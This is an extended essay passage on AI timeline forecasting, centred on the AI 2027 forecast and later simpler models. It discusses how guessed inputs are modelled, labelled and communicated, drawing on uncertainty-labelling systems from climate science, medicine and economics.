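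On Lewis's approach, the funder whose project costs 40 should pay, because 44 is more than 40, unless some cheap research could plausibly lower the 44% to below 40% first. On DiGiovanni's approach, the forecasts favour neither choice, so the funder has to decide on other grounds.

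## The case for modelling with guesses, premise by premise

Lewis and DiGiovanni disagree about how to report a guess, but both would let forecasters put numbers into models. Lifland had to defend that practice in 2025, when a reader complained that the forecast's inputs came from judgements nobody could reproduce. He answered with an argument in four steps:

1. It is important to forecast when AGI will arrive.
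2. A forecast that accounts for every significant factor needs intuitive estimates of several important inputs.
3. It is still important to try and to publish the result, because this improves public understanding and shows the forecasters' reasoning better than a vague justification would.
4. Making and publishing models like the 2025 forecast is therefore a good and important thing to do.

The reader replied that they had nothing against publishing such models, but wanted the assumptions that drive the result on the front page, along with tests of how much each one matters. DiGiovanni disputed the third step because he thought the published numbers were more exact than the evidence justified. The physicist accepted rough models as an intellectual exercise but objected to people basing life decisions on them. Lifland's conclusion does not address that objection, because he recommends publishing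 the models without saying how far anyone should trust them.

### Choices that depend on a date

Lifland uses law school to show why forecasts matter, because it costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career. An applicant might estimate a 10% chance that AGI arrives before they graduate, decide that the risk is acceptable and enrol. An applicant who refuses to estimate might ignore AGI as too speculative, which is acting as if it were far away, or avoid expensive commitments because the future is unclear, which is acting as if it could be close.

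He is right that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the choice, but deciding whether to enrol takes only a rough estimate. Suppose the degree costs $200,000, including lost wages, and then adds $30,000 a year to earnings for 40 years, or $1.2 million in total. Suppose also that AGI will either make the degree worthless on graduation day or leave its value unchanged. Enrolling pays on average if the chance that the degree becomes worthless is below 83%, so an applicant who says 10% and one who says 60% should both enrol. A forecast matters to a decision only when plausible estimates fall on both sides of such a threshold.

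Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about governments in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction. They rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal. They think it hardly matters for planning whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030, and that the important fact is the shift in informed estimates from mid-century towards the near term. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that, on the shortest credible timelines, much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready in time. A three-year programme that starts in 2026 would be ready for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027.

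The physicist thought even the very wide ranges in the 2025 forecast understated the uncertainty. He declined to offer a forecast of his own because he expected precise dates to make people overconfident. Instead, he advised looking for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the person taking them turned out to be wrong.

Lifland broadly agreed, but thought the advice was hard to follow without a definition of "extreme uncertainty". Spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next 1,000 years gives a 1% chance that it arrives in the next decade. Giving a fifth of your weight to people at AI companies who are nearly sure it will arrive within the decade makes that chance almost 20%. Both could count as extreme uncertainty, but they would justify very different plans.

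The table shows, with invented payoffs, when a robust plan can replace a forecast.

| Plan | Value if AGI comes within five years | Value if AGI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for an early date | 100 | 30 |
| Prepare for a late date | 10 | 100 |
| Hedge | 60 | 70 |

A planner who refuses to use probabilities can compare how much each plan might lose relative to the best plan for the outcome that occurs. Preparing for an early date could lose 70, preparing for a late date could lose 90, and hedging could lose at most 40, so the planner hedges. But hedging has the highest expected value only if the chance of an early date is between 37.5% and 50%. At 20% or 70%, it gives up a good deal of expected value. If hedging lost only 10 in either case, it would be the best plan for any chance from about 11% to 86%, and the planner would rarely need a forecast.

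The physicist's advice therefore works where good hedges exist, such as saving a little less or learning a skill that stays useful for decades. A writer on AI governance replied that policy work often has none. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might join the current administration now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing half of each could be a poor plan in both cases. Even a rough probability is useful to people facing that choice.

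### Including every factor or only a few

Most critics accept that a complete model of AI progress needs guesses, but they question whether a forecaster should want a complete model. When METR published its time-horizon measurements, it extrapolated them by assuming a constant doubling time. The physicist thought this was the right choice for eleven data points. He counted nine parameters in the April 2025 time-horizon model and about five more in benchmarks-and-gaps.

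The usual objection to so many parameters is overfitting, in which a flexible model fitted to data matches accidents in that data and then predicts new data badly. Lifland and Jurkovic chose most of their inputs by judgement instead of fitting them, so their model had a related problem, because every added input brings its own error and gives the forecaster another place to adjust the answer.

Leaving a factor out of a forecast is also a guess. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists factors that METR's trend line omits. Slower growth in computing power, staff and data would bend the trend down, while AI's help with research and doublings getting easier would bend it up. METR's line is right only if none of these factors matters or if they happen to cancel out. A forecast with a steady doubling time gives no probability to acceleration. Lifland thought in April 2025 that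 growth would probably be superexponential, but gave it only 45% because many people disagreed. In the interview with AXRP, he put it at 90%.

Suppose a factor's true effect on the forecast date is x months, and the forecaster's guess at x is right on average but typically off by s months. Leaving the factor out causes an error of x, and including it causes an error of about s, so it is worth including when x is larger than s. AI's contribution to research easily meets this condition. Removing it from the April model moved the median by four years, and if the true effect is anywhere near that size, a guess off by two years is better than assuming no effect.

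Whether to include small factors is harder to judge. Suppose ten factors each shift the date by 3 months, and the forecaster's guess for each is off by 6 months. If the errors are unrelated, including all ten adds an error of about 19 months (6 × √10). Leaving them out causes an error of about 9 months if the factors push in random directions, but 30 months if they all push the same way. A forecaster can therefore reasonably ignore minor details that probably cancel out, but ignoring ten minor obstacles is riskier because each one delays the date.

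Adding factors to a model also makes it easier to count the same evidence twice. Lifland and Jurkovic cited the faster doublings of 2024 as a sign that growth was superexponential, and they separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research. One reader pointed out that the research speedup could explain the faster doublings by itself. Lifland replied that the two effects were distinct. They are, but either one could still explain the same eleven data points.

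In February 2026, Kwa, the METR researcher, spent about 15 hours building a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He disliked how sensitive the larger model was to the rate at which time-horizon doublings get easier, a parameter that could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His model replaces time horizons with an estimate of the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes that this share follows an S-curve as effective compute grows.

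The model is simple enough to check roughly by hand. On an S-curve of this type, with a share f of tasks automated, ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Going from the midpoint, 37.5%, to 99% raises ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) from −0.5 to 4.6, an increase of 5.1. He assumed that each unit of increase requires the logarithm of effective compute to rise by 1.5 to 4.2. At the middle of that range, 2.85, the logarithm has to rise by 14.5, which means about two million times as much effective compute. Kwa had computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improving fivefold, or 13-fold together. At that rate, the increase takes 5.7 years and ends in the autumn of 2031. The full simulation, which has a median of 2032, also includes diminishing returns, slower growth in computing power after 2029 and the help that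 AI gives to researchers.

A reader who disagrees with this forecast can find the reason in a few minutes, which is hard to do with 33 parameters. Kwa also found that the simpler model kept the larger one's main conclusions. But he called his own inputs "basically educated guesses", so his model still relies on guesses, though fewer of them. He was deliberately conservative in some assumptions, ruling out accelerating time horizons and not modelling AI getting better at choosing which experiments to run. After METR's November report on Anthropic, some of those omissions look like guesses that progress would be slower than it was.

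### Judgement with and without a model

The remaining premise is that publishing a model is worthwhile even when it depends on guesses. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (titotal is the physicist's pen name) argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes" and that "vibes+modeling" is better. It compares the project's work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which leave a military better prepared although nobody expects them to predict the war. The analogy is a better defence of the *AI 2027* scenario than of the timelines model, because a war game does not need a median date for the invasion.

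Scott Alexander had made the general case in a 2013 essay, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. His example is a well-known problem about breast-cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess around 80%. Alexander argues that a doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is should make up a figure and do the calculation anyway. If the doctor guesses 0.3% or 3% instead of 1%, the answer is 2.4% or 20%. Both are wrong by a factor of about three, while the intuitive guess of 80% is wrong by a factor of ten.

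The doctor's formula is a theorem, and only one number in it is a guess. In an AI timeline model the formula is also a guess, and correcting Lifland's formula for AI assistance moved his median by nine months. Alexander's argument therefore applies to only part of what such a model does. A simulation correctly adds up several skewed waiting times, which people do badly in their heads, but it doesn't test whether those waiting times are the right things to add.

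Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways to use a model in his 2014 essay *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking*. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the question from several angles and weighs the conclusions each one implies, without letting any uncertain angle dominate, however extreme its result. Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas because it makes assumptions explicit, but he often prefers cluster thinking for deciding what to do.

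Suppose a reader in early 2025 put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 10%. Lifland's April time-horizon model gave about 55%. A sequence thinker who accepts the model moves to 55%, while a cluster thinker who gives it a fifth of the weight moves to 19%. When the corrections reduced the model's figure to about 30%, the sequence thinker dropped by 25 percentage points and the cluster thinker by five. Giving the model a small weight limited the effect of its errors while still changing the reader's estimate.

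The forecasters work in much the same way. The AI Futures Project compares its benchmark method with expert opinion, argument-based intuition, revenue trends and estimates based on the human brain, and each forecaster then adjusts the model's result. Some of these methods are crude, such as extrapolating revenue. In late 2025, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

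The group's best guess is that extending quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. It cites Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 both used the brain's computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Those forecasts now look good, but people remember them because they still look plausible. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom the group also praises, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed forecasts.

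The forecasters' own experience with modelling is mixed. A year before *AI 2027* came out, Lifland expected AGI in the mid-2030s. The modelling and METR's new data moved his forecast to about 2031, which was the right direction given what happened in 2026. Kokotajlo, by contrast, felt in December 2025 that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, which clashed with the new model. He concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later. Over the next eleven months he moved it earlier again, and his intuition now looks closer to the truth than the model did. He says the 2021 scenario that made his reputation was almost entirely intuitive.

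*Escape from Model-Land* (2019), by the statisticians Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, describes two ways to decide how far to trust a model. Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which the simulation is perfect, so whatever is best in the simulation is also best in reality. One way out is to compare the model's predictions with new observations repeatedly, as weather forecasters do every day. Where that is impossible, experts have to judge how well the model represents the world and state that judgment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in its 2013 report. It took the range that covered 90% of its models' results for warming by the end of the century and gave it at least a 66% chance, rather than 90%, of containing the true value. On a bell curve, a range with a real 90% chance would be up to 1.7 times as wide.

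Timeline forecasters mostly have to leave model-land by the second route, expert judgement. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026, but thought it impossible because AI had automated so little research before 2025. In December 2025, Lifland used his judgement to move the model's median later and its 90th percentile for the automated coder from 2062 to 2085, a widening of the kind Thompson and Smith recommend.

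### When a formal model is worse than none

Critics of "vibes+modeling" can point to cases where a model made people's beliefs worse. In the best-known case, the 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* projected that Soviet output could overtake American output as early as 1984 and would probably do so by 1997. The 1980 edition moved these dates to 2002 and 2012, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

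In such a projection, an economy half as large as its rival catches up in 23 years if it grows 3% a year faster, and in 35 years if it grows 2% faster. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the faster growth will last and that the official figures are accurate. Students who had never seen the projection might have had no opinion about Soviet growth, which would have been better than the opinion it gave them. The projection needed only two inputs, so overfitting was not the problem either.

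A more recent example involves an error in the calculation itself. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had average growth of −0.1% a year, and politicians in Europe and the United States cited the result in support of austerity. In 2013 three other economists obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five of the twenty countries. After they corrected this and changed some disputed choices about data and weights, average growth came to 2.2%.

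These examples show that a model can do harm by giving a weak conclusion more authority than an opinion would have had. They also support Lifland's case for publishing the details. The debt error lasted three years, partly because outsiders did not have the spreadsheet. Lifland and Jurkovic released their code in April 2025, and the physicist had found the error in it by June. The AI Futures Project paid him and Peter Johnson $500 each for their corrections. Kwa could build his simpler model because the larger one was public.

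AI leaders' forecasts in late 2026 gave outsiders nothing of this kind to check. The Free Press Journal reported in October, in *'It's Soon'*, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both men know about systems that the public has not seen, so their numbers may be better informed than a published model. But a bare 65% comes with no formula for critics to check, and if it changes next year, outsiders won't know which belief caused the change.

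Lifland's argument omits one drawback of publishing, which is that forecasts can affect what they predict, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around. A widely read forecast of AGI in 2027 might attract money and talent to AI companies or encourage governments to race each other. One critic of *AI 2027* worried that it would help people who wanted a more hostile American policy towards China. Accurate forecasts can have these effects too, but anyone who counts public understanding as a benefit of publishing should also count them.

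### The "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended the 2025 forecast as the "least bad" timelines model available. They said it was "unfortunately" the state of the art and challenged others to do better. Some readers agreed that this put the burden on the critics. If people have to act and nobody has a better model, the physicist's complaint seems to leave them with nothing to act on.

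Another reader answered that a forecast isn't good just because the others are worse. They thought AGI still needed new theoretical ideas, which nobody can schedule, so the best available forecast was a constant chance of a breakthrough each year. Under such a forecast, the expected wait never gets shorter. With a 5% chance each year, the median wait is 13.5 years, and it would still be 13.5 years after a decade without AGI.

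This alternative is simple and doesn't hide the forecaster's ignorance, but it still depends on a guess, since assuming 10% a year instead of 5% cuts the wait to 6.6 years. It also ignores all evidence of progress. The forecast would be the same whether AI could complete 14-hour tasks or only tasks of a few minutes. A forecaster who finds that implausible needs a model in which progress affects the forecast, and has to guess how much.

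The comparison is a good reason to prefer one model to another, but being the best of a handful is a poor reason to trust a model. Sarma and colleagues think the field has too few independent models and modellers, and that people who start with different beliefs about the key inputs may be largely unmoved by a model's calculations. For the reader who started at 10%, the "least bad" defence can justify giving the model more weight than a rival, but the reader still has to decide whether the models as a group deserve a fifth of the weight or a twentieth.

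### A model as a check on a worldview

The more modest defence of the forecast, that it only checks the scenario for consistency, fits the way the team worked. Lifland told AXRP that moving the scenario's events to 2028 or 2029, or making AI progress after full coding automation twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the late forecasts had little effect on the scenario. However, the model of what happens after coding automation did influence the spacing of the scenario's later milestones.

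A check like this shows what else someone has to believe to accept a forecast date. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 24 months after Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a horizon of 15 minutes. If horizons double steadily every 4.5 months, they reach about 10 hours by then, so someone who expects that pace has to believe that an AI with a ten-hour horizon could do the work of a lab's best engineers. If they instead accept Jurkovic's requirement of a 1.5-month horizon, each doubling has to take 2.4 months, and with Lifland's requirement of ten years, it has to take 1.5 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, reaching Jurkovic's horizon still takes 29 months, so someone who expects that also has to believe that AI will speed up research along the way.

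A reader who rejects any of these beliefs knows exactly where they disagree with the forecast. This works even though every input is a guess, because the calculation connects the beliefs and does not depend on any of them being true.

The check is useful only if it could have failed. With the three inputs in the calculation above, a date six months after March 2025 would have required a new doubling every two or three weeks, and most people would have abandoned that date. With 33 inputs, a forecaster can reach the same date by adjusting many of them slightly, so that no single guess looks unreasonable. A large model is useful for exploring how the factors interact, but a forecaster who wants to test a belief should start with a small one, which is harder to adjust to fit the belief.

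## How guesses are labelled and what readers make of the labels

Readers can dispute a guess only if they know it is a guess. Lifland and Jurkovic labelled their guesses in April 2025, but mostly where few readers would look. After critics complained, the team added more labels and moved them closer to the results.

### The labels on one forecast

| Date | Label | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Most gaps are "estimated much less rigorously" | Methods section of the forecast |
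| April 2025 | "Mostly an intuitive guess" (Jurkovic on feedback loops) | Appendix |
| April 2025 | The authors' medians are somewhat later than 2027 | First footnote of the scenario |
| April 2025 | "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" | Subtitle of Alexander's launch post |
| December 2025 | The forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" | Under the results table |
| December 2025 | Only some inputs rest on data | Start of the introduction to the new model |
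| By January 2026 | The authors were never confident of AGI in 2027 | Foreword of the scenario |
| August 2026 | Dates are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible" | Next to the new forecast |

The April labels were honest, and anyone who reached the appendix learned a lot from them. But Lifland and Jurkovic's summary at the top showed three columns of dates with 80% intervals and no sentence about where the inputs came from. Lifland had not considered adding one. He had assumed everyone knew that such a forecast needs guessed inputs, and he thought the three columns implied it, since FutureSearch's model median was four or five years later than his and Jurkovic's. The columns show that people disagree, but not that they disagree mostly about numbers no one can look up.

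The team also tried to signal uncertainty through the story. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave several reasons for writing two endings, including a worry that readers of a single ending would think the team was more confident in it than it was. The amount of detail in the story made the uncertainty harder to convey. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AIs develop, but the writers had to pick one outcome and describe it as if it had happened.

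One reader thought the launch had misled people. Kokotajlo's announcement called the scenario "deeply researched", and its defenders sometimes cited the length of the supporting documents. The reader agreed that the research was real but thought it had only informed the forecasts, while the publicity suggested that the forecasts followed from it.

### A graph the model did not produce

The AI 2027 website showed METR's time horizons with a curve that climbed steeply to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of this graph as companies released new AI systems. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that a new data point was consistent with it but that it was much too early to tell.

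The physicist who criticised the forecast noticed that the curve did not match the model. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the forecast used 10%. The first version also showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 30 minutes, twice its measured horizon, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look like a better fit. The team had dropped them because their horizons were too short to mean much (GPT-3's was 2 seconds), yet it kept GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds.

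Lifland said he chose the 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at about the scenario's date. The curve was a simplified stand-in for the model, and the faster shortening roughly made up for leaving out AI's help to researchers. He had planned to replace it with a real simulation run but ran out of time. Kokotajlo said the approximation had seemed good enough given the enormous error bars. When Lifland later plotted the simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, the published curve lay at the edge of the group. Lifland apologised and said he should have made this a higher priority.

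The graph's mistake more likely came from haste than from the deception one commenter alleged, because it did not favour the authors. On a typical run for that date, the new AI systems would have been slightly above the curve, which is weak evidence for even faster progress. The missing label did harm because people treated the curve as a test of the model, so each new point that landed on it seemed to confirm a forecast that had not predicted it. A caption saying that the authors had fitted the curve to the story's dates would have prevented this.

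### Why the disclaimer came late

In June 2025, Lifland agreed that readers could mistake the forecast for a plain extrapolation of data, and admitted that he had been frustrated with earlier forecasters for the same fault. But he hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because he thought people outside his community might then dismiss the forecast as useless, when he considered it quite informative. He also suspected he might be rationalising the choice he had already made.

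The reader who had complained about the publicity replied that without a disclaimer, the forecast risked a widely read takedown, which could damage its credibility more than a plain statement at the top. Lifland rejected one proposed wording, "for illustrative purposes only", as too strong, because the graphs in the forecast itself came from a model that he gave real weight.

The disclaimer appeared that December, under the results table. It repeats Lifland's argument that such a forecast cannot avoid intuitive judgement. In the introduction to its new model, the AI Futures Project wrote that the inputs without empirical support "are intuitive guesses" and invited readers who disagreed to change them on the model's website.

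Both notices are general disclaimers that apply equally to every number. Lifland took his 15-minute starting horizon from METR's tests and based his 1.7 months for specialisation on a feeling, but readers can't tell from the notice under the table which number to doubt. The website does better because readers can change an input and see at once how much the date moves.

### What a label on one number should state

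A useful label on a single guess shows readers what the number is based on, who chose it, what evidence would change it, how much the result depends on it, and whether it is an input, a model output or somebody's final judgement. The table gives this information for two of Lifland's gaps.

| | Cost and speed, 6.9 months | Specialisation, 1.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Falling AI prices, with the range widened by judgement | A feeling that it is slightly harder than parallel projects |
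| Chosen by | Lifland; Jurkovic largely shared his reasoning | Lifland |
| What would change it | Data on how quickly agents get cheaper and faster; Lifland's own correction gives 9 to 22 months | A record of how long AI companies take to adapt a model to their own projects |
| Effect of doubling it | Adds 7 months of progress at the 2024 pace | Adds less than 2 months |
| Status | Model input | Model input |

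Labelling the whole forecast this way would take about a page. Lifland and Jurkovic had already written most of the content in the appendix, which gives a basis for nearly every gap estimate and names the person who chose it. The appendix has little on what would change an estimate and nothing on how much the result depends on each one. Gregory Lewis advises saying how far a few more hours of work would move an estimate, which is one way to fill in the third row.

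The forecasters printed model results and final judgements about dates in separate rows, so a reader could see that Lifland's "2027" was one model's output and not his own median.

A forecast date should also be given with the conditions it assumes. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave dates for a world that develops AI as fast as is technically feasible. Readers who accept all of their inputs but expect governments or companies to slow development should expect later dates.

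### Labelling systems in other fields

Publishing numbers with very different origins side by side is a problem in other fields too. In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who wrote about the use of science in policy, proposed a notation called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For Lifland's cost-and-speed gap, the numeral is 6.9, the unit is months at the 2024 pace and the spread is 1 to 48. Assessment is a judgement of how much to trust that spread. Pedigree describes how people arrived at the number, usually as scores from 0 to 4 on several criteria.

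Jeroen van der Sluijs and other environmental researchers later applied pedigree scores to the inputs of models, including estimates of paint fumes in the Netherlands. They asked how closely the quantity measured matches the quantity of interest (the proxy), how much direct measurement there is, how sound the method is, and whether anyone has checked the result against independent evidence. A panel of experts normally does the scoring, but the scores below are one plausible reading of Lifland's published reasons.

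| Criterion | Cost and speed | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2: prices say a lot about cost but less about speed | 1: a comparison with another guessed gap |
| Empirical basis | 2: measured price trends, extended to an AI that does not exist yet | 0: no data |
| Method | 1: a calculation that Lifland later corrected, then widened by feel | 0: a feeling |
| Validation | 1: a rough comparison with costs on RE-Bench | 0: none |
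| Total out of 16 | 6 | 1 |

Another scorer might change some of these scores by a point, but cost and speed would stay ahead even after two such changes in each column. The gap with some of the best data in the forecast scores well under half the available points, which is the more sobering result.

Van der Sluijs and his colleagues plotted each input's pedigree against its influence on the result to show which inputs were both weak and influential. If Lifland's six gaps were independent, specialisation would account for about 0.1% of the variance in their total, so its poor pedigree hardly matters. Cost and speed would account for about 41%. Feedback loops would account for about 46%, and a chatbot produced the estimate for that gap by multiplying three guessed factors, so it most needs a prominent label.

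The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates likelihood and confidence separately, though forecasters often conflate them. Its likelihood scale gives words fixed probabilities: "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In 2021 the panel judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the planet by 2 to 5°C in the long run. It had high confidence in the lower end of that range and medium confidence in the upper end.

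A forecaster could label a gap in the same way. Lifland might be fairly sure that feedback loops will take more than a few weeks and very unsure about the top of his range, but "0.8 to 45 months" doesn't show that difference. On the IPCC's criteria, the gap estimates would probably earn low confidence, because there is little evidence and the forecasters' totals differ nearly fourfold. Under the panel's guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern and explain their reasons carefully. AI timeline forecasts should do the same.

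Fixed meanings matter because people interpret probability words very differently. After a 1951 report warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia, Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Defining the words in a separate table only partly solves this problem. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from an IPCC report, and readers took "very likely" to mean something much closer to even odds than the panel intended. Putting the percentages in the sentences themselves brought readers' interpretations closer to the panel's meaning.

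Medical guideline writers use a system called GRADE to rate evidence as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from observational studies as low. Raters lower the grade for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or a wide margin of error, and can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large. They rate the recommendation separately, as strong or weak. In September 2020 the World Health Organization strongly recommended corticosteroids for patients with severe Covid-19, based on moderate-certainty evidence. For milder cases it recommended against them only conditionally, based on low-certainty evidence.

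A recommendation can be rated strong even when the evidence for it is rated weak. A 2014 review of the organisation's guidelines found that 160 of its 289 strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of those may have been mistakes, but GRADE allows this combination when, for example, a treatment might save lives and does little harm. Separate ratings would also help with AI timelines, because someone can think the evidence for a date near 2027 is very weak and still strongly recommend preparing for it. Without separate labels, critics of the evidence and defenders of the recommendation can easily misunderstand each other.

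Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Reasoning Transparency*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2017, asks for less formality. It advises writers to open with a summary of their conclusions, indicate which considerations matter most to them, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. That support can be a careful reading of several studies or just a general impression, as long as the writer says which. By this standard, Lifland's remark that o3-mini had done his multiplication was good practice. It looks unprofessional, but it let readers repeat the calculation and see how little support it had. The forecast did less well at indicating which considerations matter most, because its appendix treats a gap that hardly affects the date the same way as one that largely determines it.

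Each system has its weakness. Pedigree scores look more exact than they are, and adding them up assumes that a weak proxy is as serious a problem as a missing check. GRADE was built for treatments that researchers can test repeatedly. Muehlhauser's approach relies on the writer's honesty and self-knowledge.

### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's March 2010 estimate that the health care bill then before Congress would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The bill would change how millions of people bought insurance and how hospitals and employers behaved, so the real effect could have been very different, but the office published a single number and newspapers repeated it without a range.

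Manski thinks one reason analysts give single numbers is that they expect their audience to reject ranges. He repeats a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast, and Johnson answers, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski recommends that analysts publish the range that follows from assumptions most people accept, and then show how it narrows as they add more contestable ones.

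The 2025 forecast avoids the most obvious version of the fault, since it gives an interval for every date in its summary. But the scenario's title is a single year, and the intervals depend on contestable assumptions, such as the 45% chance of superexponential growth. To follow Manski's advice, the forecast would have started with the wider range that results from assuming only METR's measurements and some continued progress, and then shown which further assumptions make 2027 one of the most likely years.

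### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Lifland's worry about a disclaimer concerns how readers will react, and researchers have tested similar claims. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw one noticed that the number was less certain, but trusted it and its source only slightly less. Verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower, caused most of this drop, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

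In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reached a similar conclusion about advice after 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants preferred confident advisers to ones who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a probability, and when they had to choose, they tended to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice over one who gave a certain answer.

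Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed 48 experiments on uncertainty in science communication. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reports that experts disagreed often had negative effects.

These results partly support Lifland. His 80% intervals probably reduced readers' trust only a little, but "mostly an intuitive guess" sounds a lot like "not sure". He hoped his three columns would convey uncertainty, but they show disagreement, the kind of uncertainty readers tend to react to worst. A label that gives the range and plainly states its basis ("1 to 48 months, from price trends") should work better than one that only expresses doubt.

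The evidence is indirect because most of the official figures in the van der Bles experiments had only modest uncertainty, and readers weren't being asked to make career decisions based on them. A forecast that runs from next year to after 2050 might lose more trust, and perhaps it should. Labels are meant to help people trust a number as much as it deserves, so a disclaimer that lowers trust in a weak forecast is working as intended.

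The AI 2027 team could have tested the disclaimer by showing it to a random half of the website's visitors and asking both groups whether the forecast was worth considering. About 3,100 answers would have been enough to detect a fall in the share saying yes from 50% to 45%, and almost a million people visited within weeks of the launch.

### Precision, formulas and graphs

Readers can also trust a forecast more than they should. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of them, with an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

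This is one modest experiment, and a related finding has not held up. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that adding a simple graph that contained no new information to a description of a drug raised the share of people who believed it worked from 68% to 97%. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated the study four times, with 623 people in all, and found the version with a graph no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. So there isn't enough evidence to say that the forecast's graphs and simulations persuaded people by looking scientific. Eriksson's result does suggest that a policy adviser would be more at risk of this than the physicist, who could read the code and see that the RE-Bench curve never entered the simulation. The adviser would have had to take the curve on trust.

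Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found in 2014 that people take a precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is confident. Lifland's estimate of the specialisation gap is "1.7 months" only because the model takes the geometric mean of two round numbers he chose, 0.5 and 6. A label could keep readers from mistaking that precision for confidence by giving the range first, or by writing "about 2 months" in the text while the code keeps the exact figure.

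### What survived in the news

Labels can also be lost when people repeat a forecast to others. In a 2015 experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues, 15 chains of ten people passed on information about the benefits and risks of an antibacterial chemical. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the chain, but people passed on their sense of how dangerous the chemical was much more faithfully than the facts.

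News coverage of the December 2025 model gives a real case. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner also printed, said in its sixth paragraph that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication. Neither point appeared in the headline or the opening. News sites in other countries then rewrote the story:

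- The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 kept both parts of the caveat in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, but turned the scenario's date for human extinction from the middle of 2030 into the middle of the 2030s.
- In Bulgaria, Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* also kept the caveat whole.
- In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* kept "most likely" but left out the team members with longer timelines.
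- Another Romanian site, in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), wrote that the scenario was only one of the probabilities, which is much vaguer than the single most likely year.
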